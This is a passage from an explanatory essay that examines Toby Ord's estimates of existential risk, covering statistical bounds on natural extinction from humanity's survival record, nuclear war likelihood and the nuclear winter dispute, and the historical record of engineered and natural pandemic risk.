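| 315,000 years | 1 in 10 | 1 in 137,000 | 0.07% (1 in 1,400) |
| 2 million years | 1 in 10 | 1 in 870,000 | 0.012% (1 in 8,700) |

Ord's estimate of 1 in 10,000 is slightly below the last figure in the table, so it must rest on either the 2-million-year record or some other evidence. The 200,000-year record alone is consistent with a risk several times higher. The longer record is more questionable, because several human species lived at the same time for much of those 2 million years. The genus could survive while most of its species died out, and all but one eventually did.

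The relative likelihoods in the table compare each rate with a very low one, 1 in 100 million a year, under which 200,000 years of survival would be almost certain. The probability that the true rate exceeds a bound also depends on how plausible high rates seemed before considering the survival record, so a relative likelihood of one in ten doesn't mean that this probability is 10%. Someone who began by treating every rate up to 1 in 10,000 a year as equally plausible should, after taking the record into account, think there is a 10% chance that the rate is above 1 in 87,000. If they had instead spread their belief evenly over the powers of ten between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁴, that chance would be about 0.6%. The starting point matters much less for the one-in-a-million bound, because few people would start with a belief strong enough to outweigh odds of a million to one.

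The calculation uses no information about specific hazards such as asteroids or volcanoes, so it also covers natural hazards that nobody has identified. If some unknown process in the Earth or in space had a 1% chance of killing everyone each century, humanity would almost certainly be extinct by now. Covering unknown hazards is useful because scientists discovered many of the known ones only in the last hundred years. They learned of gamma-ray bursts during the cold war, when American satellites built to detect nuclear tests picked up flashes from other galaxies. A survival bound calculated in 1930 would have included the risk from these bursts, even though no list of hazards from that time would have.

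If the rate has varied, the same calculation gives a bound on its average over the whole period. That bound applies to the present as long as the danger has not risen.

### The lucky survivors

If a billion planets each had a population of early humans facing a 1% risk of extinction every century, people would be left on about two of them after 2,000 centuries. Those survivors would look back on a long, safe history and wrongly conclude that their world wasn't dangerous. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only survivors can look at the record. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom named this kind of bias "anthropic shadow" in a 2010 paper.

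The bias would be severe if observers could only see a long record. Early humans couldn't date fossils or calculate extinction rates, and their descendants needed time to learn how. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues call this step "observerhood" and ask how the bound changes when they allow for the time it takes. They try four models. In the first, observerhood comes from a single chance event that is equally likely in any year, such as a mutation that makes complex language possible. In the second, the event becomes more likely over time, perhaps because the population grows. The third model requires several chance events in sequence, and the fourth requires only a fixed number of years.

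In the first model the bias is small, however rare the event is. As the event becomes extremely rare, the corrected likelihood approaches

e^(−μt) × (1 + μt)

The new factor, 1 + μt, makes high rates somewhat easier to reconcile with a long record, but it grows far more slowly than e^(−μt) shrinks. Setting the whole expression to one in ten gives a bound of about 1 in 51,000 a year instead of 1 in 87,000, and setting it to one in a million gives about 1 in 12,000 instead of 1 in 14,000. Both bounds rise by less than a factor of two.

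The correction is small because survivors in a dangerous world would typically have a short history. Suppose the extinction rate were 1 in 1,000 a year and observers took a million years to appear on average. Nearly every such species would die out before producing observers. The few that did produce them would typically have done so within about 1,000 years, so their scientists would find a record of survival about that long. Our record is two hundred times longer, which is good evidence that we don't live in a world like that.

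The fixed waiting time removes this protection. If observers need exactly τ years, the corrected likelihood is

e^(−μ(t − τ))

and only the years after τ count as evidence. With τ at 195,000 years, 5,000 years of evidence remain, and the one-in-ten bound rises to about 1 in 2,200 a year, or 4.5% a century. With τ at 200,000 years, the record gives no information at all about the extinction rate. The second and third models behave in much the same way if the event becomes likely steeply enough or if there are enough steps.

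Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think such models implausible. At an extinction rate of 1 in 10,000 a year, the chance of lasting 200,000 years is about 1 in 500 million (the paper prints 1 in 200 million). Anyone who thinks humanity was this lucky has to explain why it wasn't lucky by developing science early instead, and can do so only if early science was even less likely than 1 in 500 million. To make 200,000 years of survival typical at their most cautious bound, the third model needs 16 steps, which makes the chance of observers arising within the first 10,000 years less than one in a trillion. Few people can justify that much confidence about how culture develops.

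Archaeology gives some support. Symbolic art and fine stone tools became widespread in Europe and western Asia about 45,000 years ago, but parts of Africa have evidence of artwork and advanced tools from as early as 164,000 years ago. A gap of more than 100,000 years doesn't look like the result of a fixed timetable. This evidence is indirect because the step that matters in these models is science, which arose much later.

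Climate could also have limited when science developed. Baum notes that the mild, stable conditions of the last 10,000 years may have been crucial to the rise of civilization, and *Homo sapiens* has lived through only one other such period, which began about 130,000 years ago. If science could develop only in a warm period, it had just two opportunities, one of them early. At an extinction rate of 1 in 10,000 a year, the chance of surviving the 120,000 years between the two periods is about 1 in 160,000. Observers in a world that dangerous would therefore expect to find themselves in the earlier period, unless science was almost impossible then.

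Ord described a similar argument about vacuum collapse to Wiblin and colleagues. Nobody could survive a collapse to observe it, but the Earth's age can still be evidence of how often collapses happen. If they were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before a collapse reached them, and it would be very surprising to find ourselves on the Earth when other habitable planets are much older. Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark used this reasoning to argue that collapses are rare. Ord admits that the theory of selection effects is unsettled and that some versions of it would create difficulties for his book. The same uncertainty applies to the survival bound, whichever of the four models is used.

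### Checks against other species

Other species provide a check that largely avoids the selection effect, because the extinction of a rhinoceros species, for example, doesn't affect whether humans exist to study it. One fossil estimate for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species per year, which makes μ about 1 in 560,000 for a typical species. Other fossil estimates are lower. All of them are well below the bounds from 200,000 years of survival, though the first is slightly above the bound from 2 million years. Humans may be safer than a typical mammal because we live almost everywhere and eat almost anything, but our large bodies and long generations are reasons to expect a higher risk.

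Our closest relatives had somewhat higher extinction rates than most mammals. The median hominin species lasted about 620,000 years in the fossil record, which Snyder-Beattie and colleagues raise to 970,000 years to allow for missing fossils. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years. These lifetimes imply an extinction rate of roughly one in a million per year. That rate probably overstates the purely natural risk, because our own ancestors may have driven some of the other species to extinction.

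Mass extinctions are rarer still. The fossil record contains five major ones in the last 541 million years, or 18 counting lesser ones, which is about one every 30 million years. A natural human extinction rate near 1 in 14,000 a year would therefore have to come mostly from causes that killed humans without killing many other species.

Supereruptions are the only hazard in the table that comes close to the bound. The 2018 estimate of 1 in 17,000 exceeds the bound of 1 in 87,000. It is slightly below Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' most cautious figure, 1 in 14,000, although they say it exceeds that too. Exceeding the bound would be a contradiction only if supereruptions usually killed everyone. The best test of that is the eruption of Toba, in what is now Indonesia, about 74,000 years ago, which was the largest of the last 2 million years.

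In 1998 the anthropologist Stanley Ambrose argued that the Toba eruption had caused a bottleneck, a sharp fall in population that leaves its mark in the genes of later generations. A 2009 climate model supported the idea of a disaster, with worldwide cooling of 8 to 17°C. Most later evidence suggests that humanity did not come close to dying out, which weakens the case that our survival was mostly luck. Sediments from Lake Malawi contain no sign of a volcanic winter in East Africa, people at a site in South Africa thrived before and after the eruption, and hominins in India also seem to have survived it. Baum cites a 2021 model with cooling of less than 4°C in the parts of Africa where people lived. Most other great apes show no genetic bottleneck at that time, with eastern chimpanzees and Sumatran orangutans as possible exceptions.

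This evidence doesn't exclude a short, severe famine followed by a quick recovery, because climate records that average over decades might not show one. But near misses are especially useful for judging the survival bound, because the selection effect hides them much less than it hides extinctions. A disaster that killed 90% of humanity would have left descendants who could find traces of it. If natural extinctions were common and we had merely been lucky, we would expect to find several near misses, but even the best-known candidate is now doubtful.

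### What modern society changes

Baum accepts that natural hazards which nobody could survive must be rare. But he argues that the survival record tells us little about whether a global civilization would recover from other hazards. For nearly all of the 200,000 years, people lived in small groups that found their own food, without electricity grids or imports.

The difference matters because existential catastrophe includes unrecoverable collapse, and the survival bound covers only extinction. Civilization of any kind is about 10,000 years old. Putting that figure into the formula gives a one-in-ten bound of about 2.3% a century, more than 200 times Ord's total for natural risk. Two centuries of industrial society give a bound of nearly 70% a century, too high to offer any reassurance. These bounds are high because short records can exclude very little, and they are not estimates of the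 danger.

Solar storms are an example. In 1859 a large one, now named after the astronomer Richard Carrington, disrupted telegraph systems. Estimates of how often such storms occur range from once a century to once every 500 years, and there were stronger ones in 660 BCE, 775 CE and 994 CE. These storms would have done no noticeable harm to a hunter or a medieval farmer, so people could have survived hundreds of them without learning anything about the danger to a power grid. Researchers estimate that a repeat today could cause up to trillions of dollars in damage and that recovery would take several years. They don't predict the collapse of civilization, but Baum points out that researchers haven't examined that possibility directly and have paid less attention to the stronger storms.

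Natural events can also set off human-made disasters. In 1967 a solar storm interfered with American early-warning radar in Alaska, and US forces suspected that the Soviet Union was jamming it before an attack. Small asteroids exploding in the atmosphere prompted some military reaction at least seven times between 1990 and 2018. If governments someday cool the planet by keeping particles in the stratosphere, a pandemic or solar storm might stop the work and cause rapid warming on top of the first disaster.

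Baum uses w for the long-term harm of a collapse as a fraction of the harm of extinction. If survivors nearly always rebuild, w is close to 0 and a bound on extinction covers most of the long-term harm. If they often fail, w is large, and natural risk could be much greater than the record of survival suggests. Baum leaves the value of w open and calls his conclusions about the size of the risk tentative. Ord's figure of 1 in 10,000 for natural existential risk therefore depends on his optimism about recovery as well as on the survival bound.

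Modern society has reduced some dangers. *Homo sapiens* spent roughly its first 130,000 years in Africa, when a disaster on that continent might have killed everyone. People now live on every continent, grow many different crops and can store food. Ord thinks these changes have made humanity safer overall. That is plausible for extinction, since a few survivors anywhere would be enough for the species to continue, but less clear for civilization, which depends on trade that a disaster would disrupt.

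Natural pandemics are the hardest case because modern life might make them more likely to cause extinction. Manheim (2018), in *Questioning Estimates of Natural Pandemic Risk*, argues that the probability of very large natural pandemics is more uncertain than the historical record suggests. Suppose a disease killed everyone in an isolated valley 50,000 years ago and then died out for lack of new hosts. Humanity would have survived, and archaeologists would probably find no trace of the disease. Our record of survival could therefore include many outbreaks that air travel would make catastrophic today. Factory farms and larger populations in closer contact with wildlife also give diseases more chances to pass from animals to people.

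The argument shows that the bound doesn't apply to natural disease, but not that the risk is high. Medicine, quarantine and the spread of humanity to remote places all reduce it. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins know of no credible account of how a natural pandemic could be the main cause of human extinction. Infectious disease contributed to only 3.7% of known species extinctions since 1500. In the worst known case, diseases that Europeans brought to the Americas may have killed 90% of the people there, but many survived. *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse?* reports that participants at the 2008 conference on catastrophic risk gave a median estimate of 5% for a natural pandemic that kills more than a billion people by 2100, and 0.05% for one that causes extinction. Ord's figure of 0.01% a century has no firmer basis in data.

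Snyder-Beattie and colleagues accept that modern conditions can amplify natural hazards, and they use the bound to calculate by how much. If someone believes that natural disease has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing extinction, they must also believe that human activity has multiplied the old risk by at least 14, or by 870 on the tightest bound. Nearly all of the danger would then come from the way people live. This answers Baum on what to call the risk, but his practical point stands. Someone who reads that natural risk is 1 in 10,000 might reasonably decide not to protect the power grid from solar storms, but the survival record does not support that decision.

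### From natural risks to human-made ones

No comparable record exists for nuclear weapons, engineered viruses or advanced AI, but that does not show that these dangers are large. Baum describes a rule that estimates the yearly probability of something that has never happened by dividing 1 by three times the number of years in which it could have happened. The rule gives about 2 in a million for natural hazards, based on 200,000 years, and about 4 in 1,000 for nuclear weapons, based on the 77 years between the first one and his paper. The second estimate is roughly two thousand times higher only because the record is shorter. The rule would give the same 4 in 1,000 for extinction caused by any other invention of 1945, however harmless.

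Ord argues that someone who knew nothing about the Earth's history might think asteroids and nuclear weapons were both plausible ways for humanity to end. Learning that humanity has survived 2,000 centuries of asteroids should sharply lower that person's estimate of the risk from asteroids. It should barely change their estimate of the risk from nuclear weapons, which have existed for less than one of those centuries. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that this argument "doesn't show that the anthropogenic risks are high". It removes a reason for thinking they are low, but showing that they are high requires evidence about each one.

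Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that human-made risks are probably greater than natural ones, but admit that this comparison relies far more on speculation. Their main example combines President Kennedy's estimate of the odds of nuclear war in 1962 with an assumption that one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction. This puts the risk for that year at more than four times their most cautious upper bound on natural risk, but the "one in a thousand" is only an illustration, and a much smaller fraction would reverse the result. The more recent *When Communication Enables Catastrophe* uses the documented close calls of the nuclear age to model how long a civilization with weapons on high alert might last. The resulting risk is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 a year, far above the natural background, although too few years have passed since the cold war to estimate today's risk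 precisely.

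## Nuclear war

Ord puts the existential risk from nuclear war over the next hundred years at 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000. He told Wiblin and colleagues that he sees about a 5% chance of a full-scale nuclear war in that period and about a 2% chance that such a war would end humanity's potential, and the 0.1% is the product of the two. The 5% is a judgement about governments, crises and accidents, while the 2% depends mostly on how smoke would affect the climate and food supply.

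### How likely is a large nuclear war?

The world probably came closest to nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis. In October 1962, American spy planes photographed launch sites that Soviet troops were building in Cuba for missiles that could reach much of the United States. President Kennedy ordered a naval blockade, and for almost two weeks both sides prepared for war. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, then agreed to remove the missiles. In return, Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to withdraw American missiles from Turkey. Kennedy put the odds of war at "somewhere between one out of three and even".

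Neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev fully controlled events during the Cuban Missile Crisis. On its most dangerous day, US Navy crews dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts, the captain wanted to fire it and a senior officer, Vasily Arkhipov, talked him out of it. Messages between Washington and Moscow were so slow that the two governments later set up a direct line.

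Other close calls began with false warnings. On 9 November 1979 screens in American command centres showed a massive Soviet missile attack, because data from a training exercise had got into the live warning system. Officers checked the radars and satellites within minutes and found no sign of an attack. On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five missiles coming from the United States. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors it was a false alarm, partly because he thought a real first strike would involve far more than five. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had set off the warning.

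Calculating an annual risk from such episodes requires both the number of near misses and the chance that each would have led to war. As a hypothetical example, ten serious incidents in eighty years would imply a risk of 1.25% a year if each had a 10% chance of leading to war, and 0.125% if each had a 1% chance. Historians can work on the count, though governments keep secrets and witnesses disagree. One American airman says that in another false alarm in 1962, commanders sent two men to shoot a lieutenant if he kept refusing to abort a launch, and whether to count that incident depends on whether one believes him.

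Nobody can observe the chance that a near miss would have led to nuclear war, because every incident so far has ended without one. The same incident can also support opposite conclusions. The 1979 false alarm shows that warning systems fail, but also that officers check them. In May 2025 India attacked Pakistani air and missile bases that probably have nuclear roles, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). Both governments then took steps to avoid escalation, so the conflict could count as either a near miss or an example of restraint.

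*Preliminary Automated Determination of Edibility of Alternative Foods*, a paper on what people could eat after a global catastrophe, cites two quantitative models that put the chance of full-scale nuclear war at about 1% a year. At that rate, the chance of at least one such war in a century is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Ord's estimate of 5% a century is equivalent to about 0.05% a year, a twentieth of the models' rate.

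The absence of nuclear war so far is only weak evidence about which annual rate is right. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, 77 years ago. The chance of avoiding nuclear war for 77 years is 46% if the risk is 1% a year and 96% if it is Ord's 0.05%, so the record favours Ord's rate by only about two to one. It is better evidence against very high rates, since at 5% a year the chance would have been about 2%.

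### From burning cities to failed harvests

In the worst forecasts, most deaths come after the explosions, from a "nuclear winter". Scientists including the astronomer Carl Sagan proposed this effect in 1983. *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), which the US Congress ordered from the National Academies, the country's main scientific advisory body, sets out the steps that could lead to a nuclear winter.

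The heat of the explosions would ignite buildings, vehicles and fuel kilometres away, and more fires could start in the rubble left by the blast. Where there was enough to burn, separate fires might merge into a firestorm, whose heat drives a column of smoke upwards. Rain and snow remove soot from the lower atmosphere fairly quickly, but soot that reaches the stratosphere, the layer above the weather, can stay there for years. It absorbs sunlight, warms the air around it, rises further and spreads around the world.

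In a simulation that the magazine Eos describes, sunlight at the surface falls by about 75% in the first couple of years, rainfall falls by about 58%, and the temperature drops to nearly 10°C below normal. Crops would fail from cold, darkness and drought, and monsoons would weaken or disappear.

Xia and colleagues (2022) used climate, crop and fishery models to estimate the famine that would follow a nuclear war. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins report that Xia and colleagues found more than 2 billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia. In the US-Russia scenario, 4,400 weapons kill about 360 million people directly and put 150 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere. Three or four years later, the main crops yield about 90% fewer calories than before the war.

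These death tolls also depend on how people respond. The model assumes that countries stop trading food and that people eat half of the grain now fed to livestock. In the worst India-Pakistan case, with 47 million tonnes of soot, about 2.5 billion people would starve. There would be enough food for everyone if people ate all the crops now used as feed, wasted no food at home and shared food equally around the world. That is unlikely after a nuclear war, but some trade and rationing could save a great many lives.

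### The dispute over the soot

*Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (Reisner et al., 2018) found no nuclear winter. The study came from Los Alamos, one of the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons. It doesn't directly contradict the estimate of 5 billion deaths, because it covers a much smaller war, in which India and Pakistan each explode fifty 15-kiloton weapons. Earlier studies of that war had assumed about 5 million tonnes of soot in the upper atmosphere. With that amount, Xia and colleagues find that about 255 million people would be without food.

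Reisner and colleagues simulated the fires instead of assuming how much soot they would send up. The simulated fires produced about 3.7 million tonnes of soot, not much less than the 5 million tonnes assumed in earlier studies, but nearly all of it stayed below about 12 km, where the weather soon removed it. The effect on global temperature was small and lasted no more than five years. When they instead put 5 million tonnes of soot directly at a height of 9 to 13 km, their climate model gave much the same cooling as the earlier studies. The two sides therefore largely agree about what high-altitude soot would do. They disagree about the source of the soot and the kind of fire that would follow, as *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020) explains.

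*Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (2020), which models the same war, found that global temperatures would fall by 1 to 1.5°C if dense city centres burned but would hardly change if only suburbs did, according to ZME Science. Dense centres have more fuel in a small area, so their fires are hotter and send smoke higher.

Both sides also cite forest fires. Reisner and colleagues say that large forest fires and volcanic eruptions support their finding. But smoke from the Canadian fires of 2017 and the Australian fires of 2019 and 2020 rose into the stratosphere and stayed there for months, which confirms that sunlight can lift smoke in the way nuclear winter requires. These fires don't show how much soot a burning city would send up, since they put at most 20,000 tonnes of soot into the stratosphere, 1/250 of the amount in the smallest war scenario.

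The National Academies did no modelling of their own and did not settle the dispute. They found that uncertainty accumulates at every step and is greatest for the fires, their smoke and how societies would respond. Old city fires may be poor guides because building materials have changed, and researchers know little about how rubble burns. The largest war they propose for future studies involves 2,000 warheads, fewer than half the 4,400 in the 5-billion-death scenario. All nine nuclear-armed states together had 4,012 warheads deployed in January 2026, so that scenario would require some from storage. A war half the size might still cause more than half the cooling, because extra soot makes less difference once the sky is already dark.

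Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, observes that researchers at universities and civilian agencies have mostly predicted severe cooling after a nuclear war, while those at the weapons laboratories have mostly doubted it. In the 1980s Sagan argued that even a successful first strike could ruin the attacker's climate, and the physicist Edward Teller, of the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, replied that the science was too uncertain. Ross thinks the laboratories have an interest in the answer, because threatening a first strike is not credible if the strike would starve the attacker. Their work should therefore be checked independently, but university scientists who favour disarmament have commitments too, and we cannot learn how high soot would rise by examining either side's motives. Comparing the models on identical fires could help, and the National Academies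 recommend a programme of such comparisons.

A United Nations panel of 21 experts is studying the effects of nuclear war and will report to the General Assembly in 2027, according to *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*, from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). The panel will also consider radiation, which the American report left out. It was still consulting governments and scientists in April 2026 and has not yet published its findings.

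### Why famine would probably leave survivors

Even the most severe famine estimate doesn't imply extinction. Xia and colleagues' figures cover 6.7 billion people, the 2010 population of the countries they studied. Subtracting 5.3 billion deaths from hunger and 360 million from the explosions leaves about a billion people alive.

Some survivors would live in fairly good places. In the model, Australia can still grow enough wheat to feed its people, and New Zealand suffers less than most countries. Ord also mentions New Zealand and south-eastern Australia, which have long coasts and good fishing, and he doubts that New Zealand would lose its industrial society. It might have to do without new microchips. Crop models leave out other problems, such as refugees and shortages of fuel and spare parts, but these would fall far short of killing everyone.

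People could also adapt more than the famine model assumes. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* examines how New Zealand could feed itself on hardy crops if all its trade stopped. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* looks for balanced diets that people could produce with 150 million tonnes of soot in the atmosphere. Such plans might fail, especially without working industry, but humanity would go extinct only if they failed everywhere.

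Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that he had expected a higher risk before he researched the book. He changed his mind mainly because the scientists now working on nuclear winter, whom one might expect to hold the most alarming views, don't say it could cause extinction. Ord acknowledges that Sagan thought it could. He also concluded that fallout from even the largest Cold War arsenals would not have threatened extinction. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins likewise consider direct extinction unlikely, but they warn that a nuclear war would leave humanity much less able to deal with other threats.

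Collapse without recovery is harder to rule out. Ord's demanding standard for it requires that civilization disappear everywhere, leaving the world roughly as it was 15,000 years ago, and that the survivors be more likely to die out eventually than to rebuild. He finds it very hard to see how a nuclear war could destroy civilization everywhere. The Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of Europe's people without ending civilization there, though it left farms and tools intact and the climate largely unchanged.

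A less complete collapse might also be an existential catastrophe. Farming and cities arose independently several times, but there has been only one industrial revolution, as Wiblin pointed out to Ord. If it depended on unusual luck, survivors might rebuild farms and cities but never industrialize again. Ord says that some people put the chance of recovery at 99.9%, while others put it at 10%. Both estimates are hard to defend with so little evidence.

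### Ord's estimate and the Kennedy calculation

Ord's 2% therefore mainly allows for what the models may leave out. Nuclear weapons existed for 38 years before anyone proposed nuclear winter, so there may be another serious effect that nobody has found. A future arms race might also produce far larger arsenals. These are good reasons for a figure above zero, but not for choosing 2% over 0.2% or 5%.

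Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use a lower figure, 1 in 1,000, in their comparison of nuclear and natural risk. With the lower of Kennedy's odds, the risk of extinction in 1962 was:

1/3 × 1/1,000 = 1/3,000

This risk is more than four times their most cautious bound on natural risk, 1 in 14,000 a year. But the 1 in 1,000 is an assumption, and if the true fraction were below about 1 in 4,700, the risk would fall below that bound. Kennedy's odds are also a personal estimate, although he was better placed than almost anyone to make one.

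The calculation also uses the most dangerous year. If there had been no risk in any other year since 1945, the average would be about 1 in 240,000 a year. That is far below the cautious bound on natural risk but above the tightest bound, 1 in 870,000. The comparison supports the claim that nuclear risk can exceed natural risk in a crisis, but it is much weaker evidence about ordinary years.

The table combines the two estimates of how likely a war is with the two estimates of how likely a war is to cause an existential catastrophe. The 0.1% covers only extinction, while Ord's 2% also covers unrecoverable collapse.

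| Chance of full-scale war in a century | If 0.1% of wars are existential | If 2% of wars are existential |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (Ord) | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 63% (1% a year) | about 1 in 1,600 | about 1 in 80 |

The highest result is about 250 times the lowest, and someone could defend any of the four. Ord's figure lies between the extremes because he combines a fairly low chance of war with a fairly high chance that such a war would be existential.

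### Arsenals and treaties since 2020

In his 2024 update, Ord said that nuclear risk had risen, though he gave no new number. When he wrote *The Precipice*, he had thought war between great powers within the decade almost unthinkable. Then Russia invaded Ukraine, both Russia and the United States spoke of devastating nuclear retaliation, and some people called for a no-fly zone that could have led American and Russian forces to shoot at each other. Ord didn't think this was as dangerous as the Cuban Missile Crisis. But he expected arsenals to grow again, and he noted that the MacArthur Foundation, which had supplied about 45% of all funding for work to reduce nuclear risk, had withdrawn from the field.

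The invasion mainly affects the chance of war. Larger arsenals could also affect the chance that a war ends humanity. Ord's 2020 estimate was low partly because he knew of no scientific account of how existing arsenals could cause extinction, which is less reassuring as arsenals grow.

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026. It allowed each country to deploy up to 1,550 long-range warheads on no more than 700 missiles and bombers. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 and stopped sharing data, but American officials judged that it stayed at or close to the limits. In September 2025 Russia offered to keep to them for another year, without inspections. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, President Trump said this sounded like a good idea but apparently made no formal reply. Hours after the treaty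 expired, he called for a new treaty instead of an extension of the limits (Sasipornkarn, 2026, *Trump says new nuclear treaty needed to replace New START*). In June there was still no successor, leaving these weapons without treaty limits for the first time since 1972.

SIPRI estimates that the nine nuclear-armed states had 12,187 warheads in January 2026, down from more than 70,000 at the peak in the 1980s. About 9,745 of them were available for use, including between 2,100 and 2,200 on high alert, and the rest were mostly old warheads awaiting dismantlement. The total has fallen almost every year since the cold war because Russia and the United States have dismantled old warheads faster than they have deployed new ones, but SIPRI expects that trend to reverse. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) reports that the number available for use has already risen by about 130 in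 a year. China, with around 620 warheads, is expanding its arsenal faster than any other country.

Without New START, Russia and the United States could both deploy more of their stored warheads. The Federation of American Scientists calculates that the United States could load its bombers within days or weeks, while adding warheads to submarines would take many months. If both countries loaded every missile and bomber to the maximum, their deployed forces could nearly double, though the federation considers that highly unlikely. Even then, the world would have far fewer warheads than in the 1980s. The treaty's end therefore probably matters more for the chance of war, because each government now knows less about the other's forces and has more reason to plan for the worst. Ord worries about extinction from a longer arms race, which might eventually produce ten or a hundred times as many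 weapons.

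## Engineered pandemics

Ord puts the existential risk from engineered pandemics over the next hundred years at 1 in 30, compared with 1 in 10,000 for natural ones. An engineered pandemic starts with a germ that people have deliberately altered, whether they release it by accident or on purpose. No pandemic has been shown to be engineered, so the 1 in 30 estimate depends on judgements about what people could make and whether anyone would use it.

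### Why a designed disease could be worse

The worst natural pandemics killed a large share of humanity without threatening to kill all of it. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that the Black Death killed between 5% and 14% of the world's people. The epidemics that followed Europeans to the Americas after 1492 may have killed about 10%, and the influenza of 1918 about 5%. Some communities lost far more. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, report that 98% of the Western Abenaki of north-eastern America died. Disease has wiped out some amphibian species, but the only mammal they name as lost this way is a species of rat on Christmas Island.

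A germ leaves more descendants if it infects more hosts, and people who die quickly or are too ill to get up infect fewer others. Natural selection therefore favors lethality only where it helps the germ spread. A weapon maker can aim for lethality directly, and Ord gives this as the main reason for the gap between his two figures.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie add that no known disease combines all the worst traits, although each trait exists in some disease. Untreated rabies kills nearly everyone who develops it, and the 1918 influenza reached almost every community on Earth. Biotechnology might let someone combine such traits. Researchers do not know how far a designer could escape the limits on natural diseases, and they have good reason not to discuss the question in detail.

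Ord thinks humanity's record of survival makes extinction by a natural pandemic very unlikely, even allowing for the ways modern life spreads disease. Most of his 1 in 10,000 estimate therefore comes from the chance that a natural pandemic causes a collapse without recovery. In *Exaggerating the risks*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2023) objects that Ord never argues for that chance, and doubts that 10,000 repeats of Covid would produce even one existential catastrophe. Steven Byrnes replied online that the right comparison is with 10,000 different natural pandemics, some of them much deadlier than Covid. Byrnes is right about the comparison, but Ord's estimate of the chance of unrecoverable collapse still lacks an argument.

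### Accidents, states and small groups

Dangerous germs have escaped from laboratories many times. Wiblin and colleagues cite examples from Ord's book, including SARS, which got out of a virology institute in Beijing in 2004, and 45 litres of concentrated polio virus that a drug company accidentally released into a Belgian river in 2014. In 2007 foot-and-mouth disease, which infects livestock, leaked from a badly maintained pipe at a British high-security laboratory. The laboratory made repairs and got its licence back, but had another leak two weeks later.

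None of those germs could have ended humanity. More worrying accidents might come from "gain-of-function" research, in which scientists make a germ more infectious or more deadly, partly to learn which changes to watch for in the wild. Ord said in 2020 that little of his 1 in 30 comes from this research, because the altered germs are only somewhat worse than natural ones. Yet in his 2024 update he called it one of the sources of extreme pandemics that had most concerned him in the book. Both statements can be true if he meant pandemics that kill a great many people without destroying humanity's potential, but they leave some doubt about how much of the 1 in 30 comes from accidents.

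States have had far more money and skill than anyone else who wanted biological weapons. Millett and Snyder-Beattie list eleven countries that ran offensive programmes between 1915 and 2000. Japan's attacks on Chinese towns caused an average of about 330 casualties each, and one led to an outbreak that killed an estimated 30,000 people. The Soviet programme was the largest. Ord, quoted by Thorstad, describes more than a dozen secret laboratories, 9,000 scientists, and stockpiles of smallpox and plague that reportedly exceeded 20 tons. The work continued for many years after the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons.

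Thorstad complains that Ord leaves out how little the Soviet bioweapons programme achieved. He quotes a weapons expert who concluded that in 20 years it never produced a weapon that would have changed the outcome of a battle. An army has little use for a disease that kills its own side, and neither Ord nor Millett and Snyder-Beattie know of any state that tried to make a pathogen capable of threatening all of humanity. They worry that a government might build one as a deterrent. Thorstad replies that nuclear weapons already offer a much more targeted deterrent, and that a single sentence in Ord's book isn't enough to support the idea.

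If a state did try, the convention would probably not catch it. The convention has no effective means of inspection, partly because biological weapons work is harder to detect than nuclear work. In 2017 it had three permanent staff, who cost less than $1 million a year, while the body that enforces the ban on chemical weapons had more than 450 posts and a budget of about $77 million.

Ord guesses that over the whole century small groups contribute more to the risk than states do. Small groups are much weaker than states at present, but biological techniques become easier very quickly. Ord gives two examples from genetic engineering in which students could repeat a breakthrough about a year after leading scientists first achieved it. As more people become able to use such techniques, the chance grows that one of them wants to kill everyone.

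The usual example of such a motive is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with several thousand members, including trained chemists and biologists. In 1995 it released the nerve gas sarin on Tokyo commuter trains, killing 13 people and injuring thousands, according to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026). It also tried and failed to turn anthrax into a weapon. Ord writes that the cult wanted to destroy humanity, and Millett and Snyder-Beattie say much the same. Thorstad says the research record clearly shows that this is false. Even if he is right about Aum, Millett and Snyder-Beattie also name the Gaia Liberation Front, which argued in writing for human extinction by engineered viruses, and R.I.S.E., which wanted to destroy most of humanity with biological weapons. Some groups have had the motive, but so far they have had very little ability to act on it.

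### Estimates from the historical record

Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimated the risk of extinction from engineered disease in three ways. The first used the 2008 conference survey, in which the median estimate for an engineered pandemic was 2% by 2100. This is close to Ord's figure, but the participants had no training in making such estimates, and the organisers did not correct for who chose to answer.

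Their second method starts from a detailed study of research on especially dangerous germs. It put the chance that an accident in an American laboratory would start a global pandemic at between 0.002% and 0.1% a year. Millett and Snyder-Beattie doubled this to include deliberate misuse, then multiplied it by four because they assumed that the United States does a quarter of the world's research of this kind. They also assumed that 1 in 10,000 of the resulting pandemics would be existential. At the top of the range, the calculation is:

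0.1% × 2 × 4 × 1/10,000 = 8 × 10⁻⁷ a year

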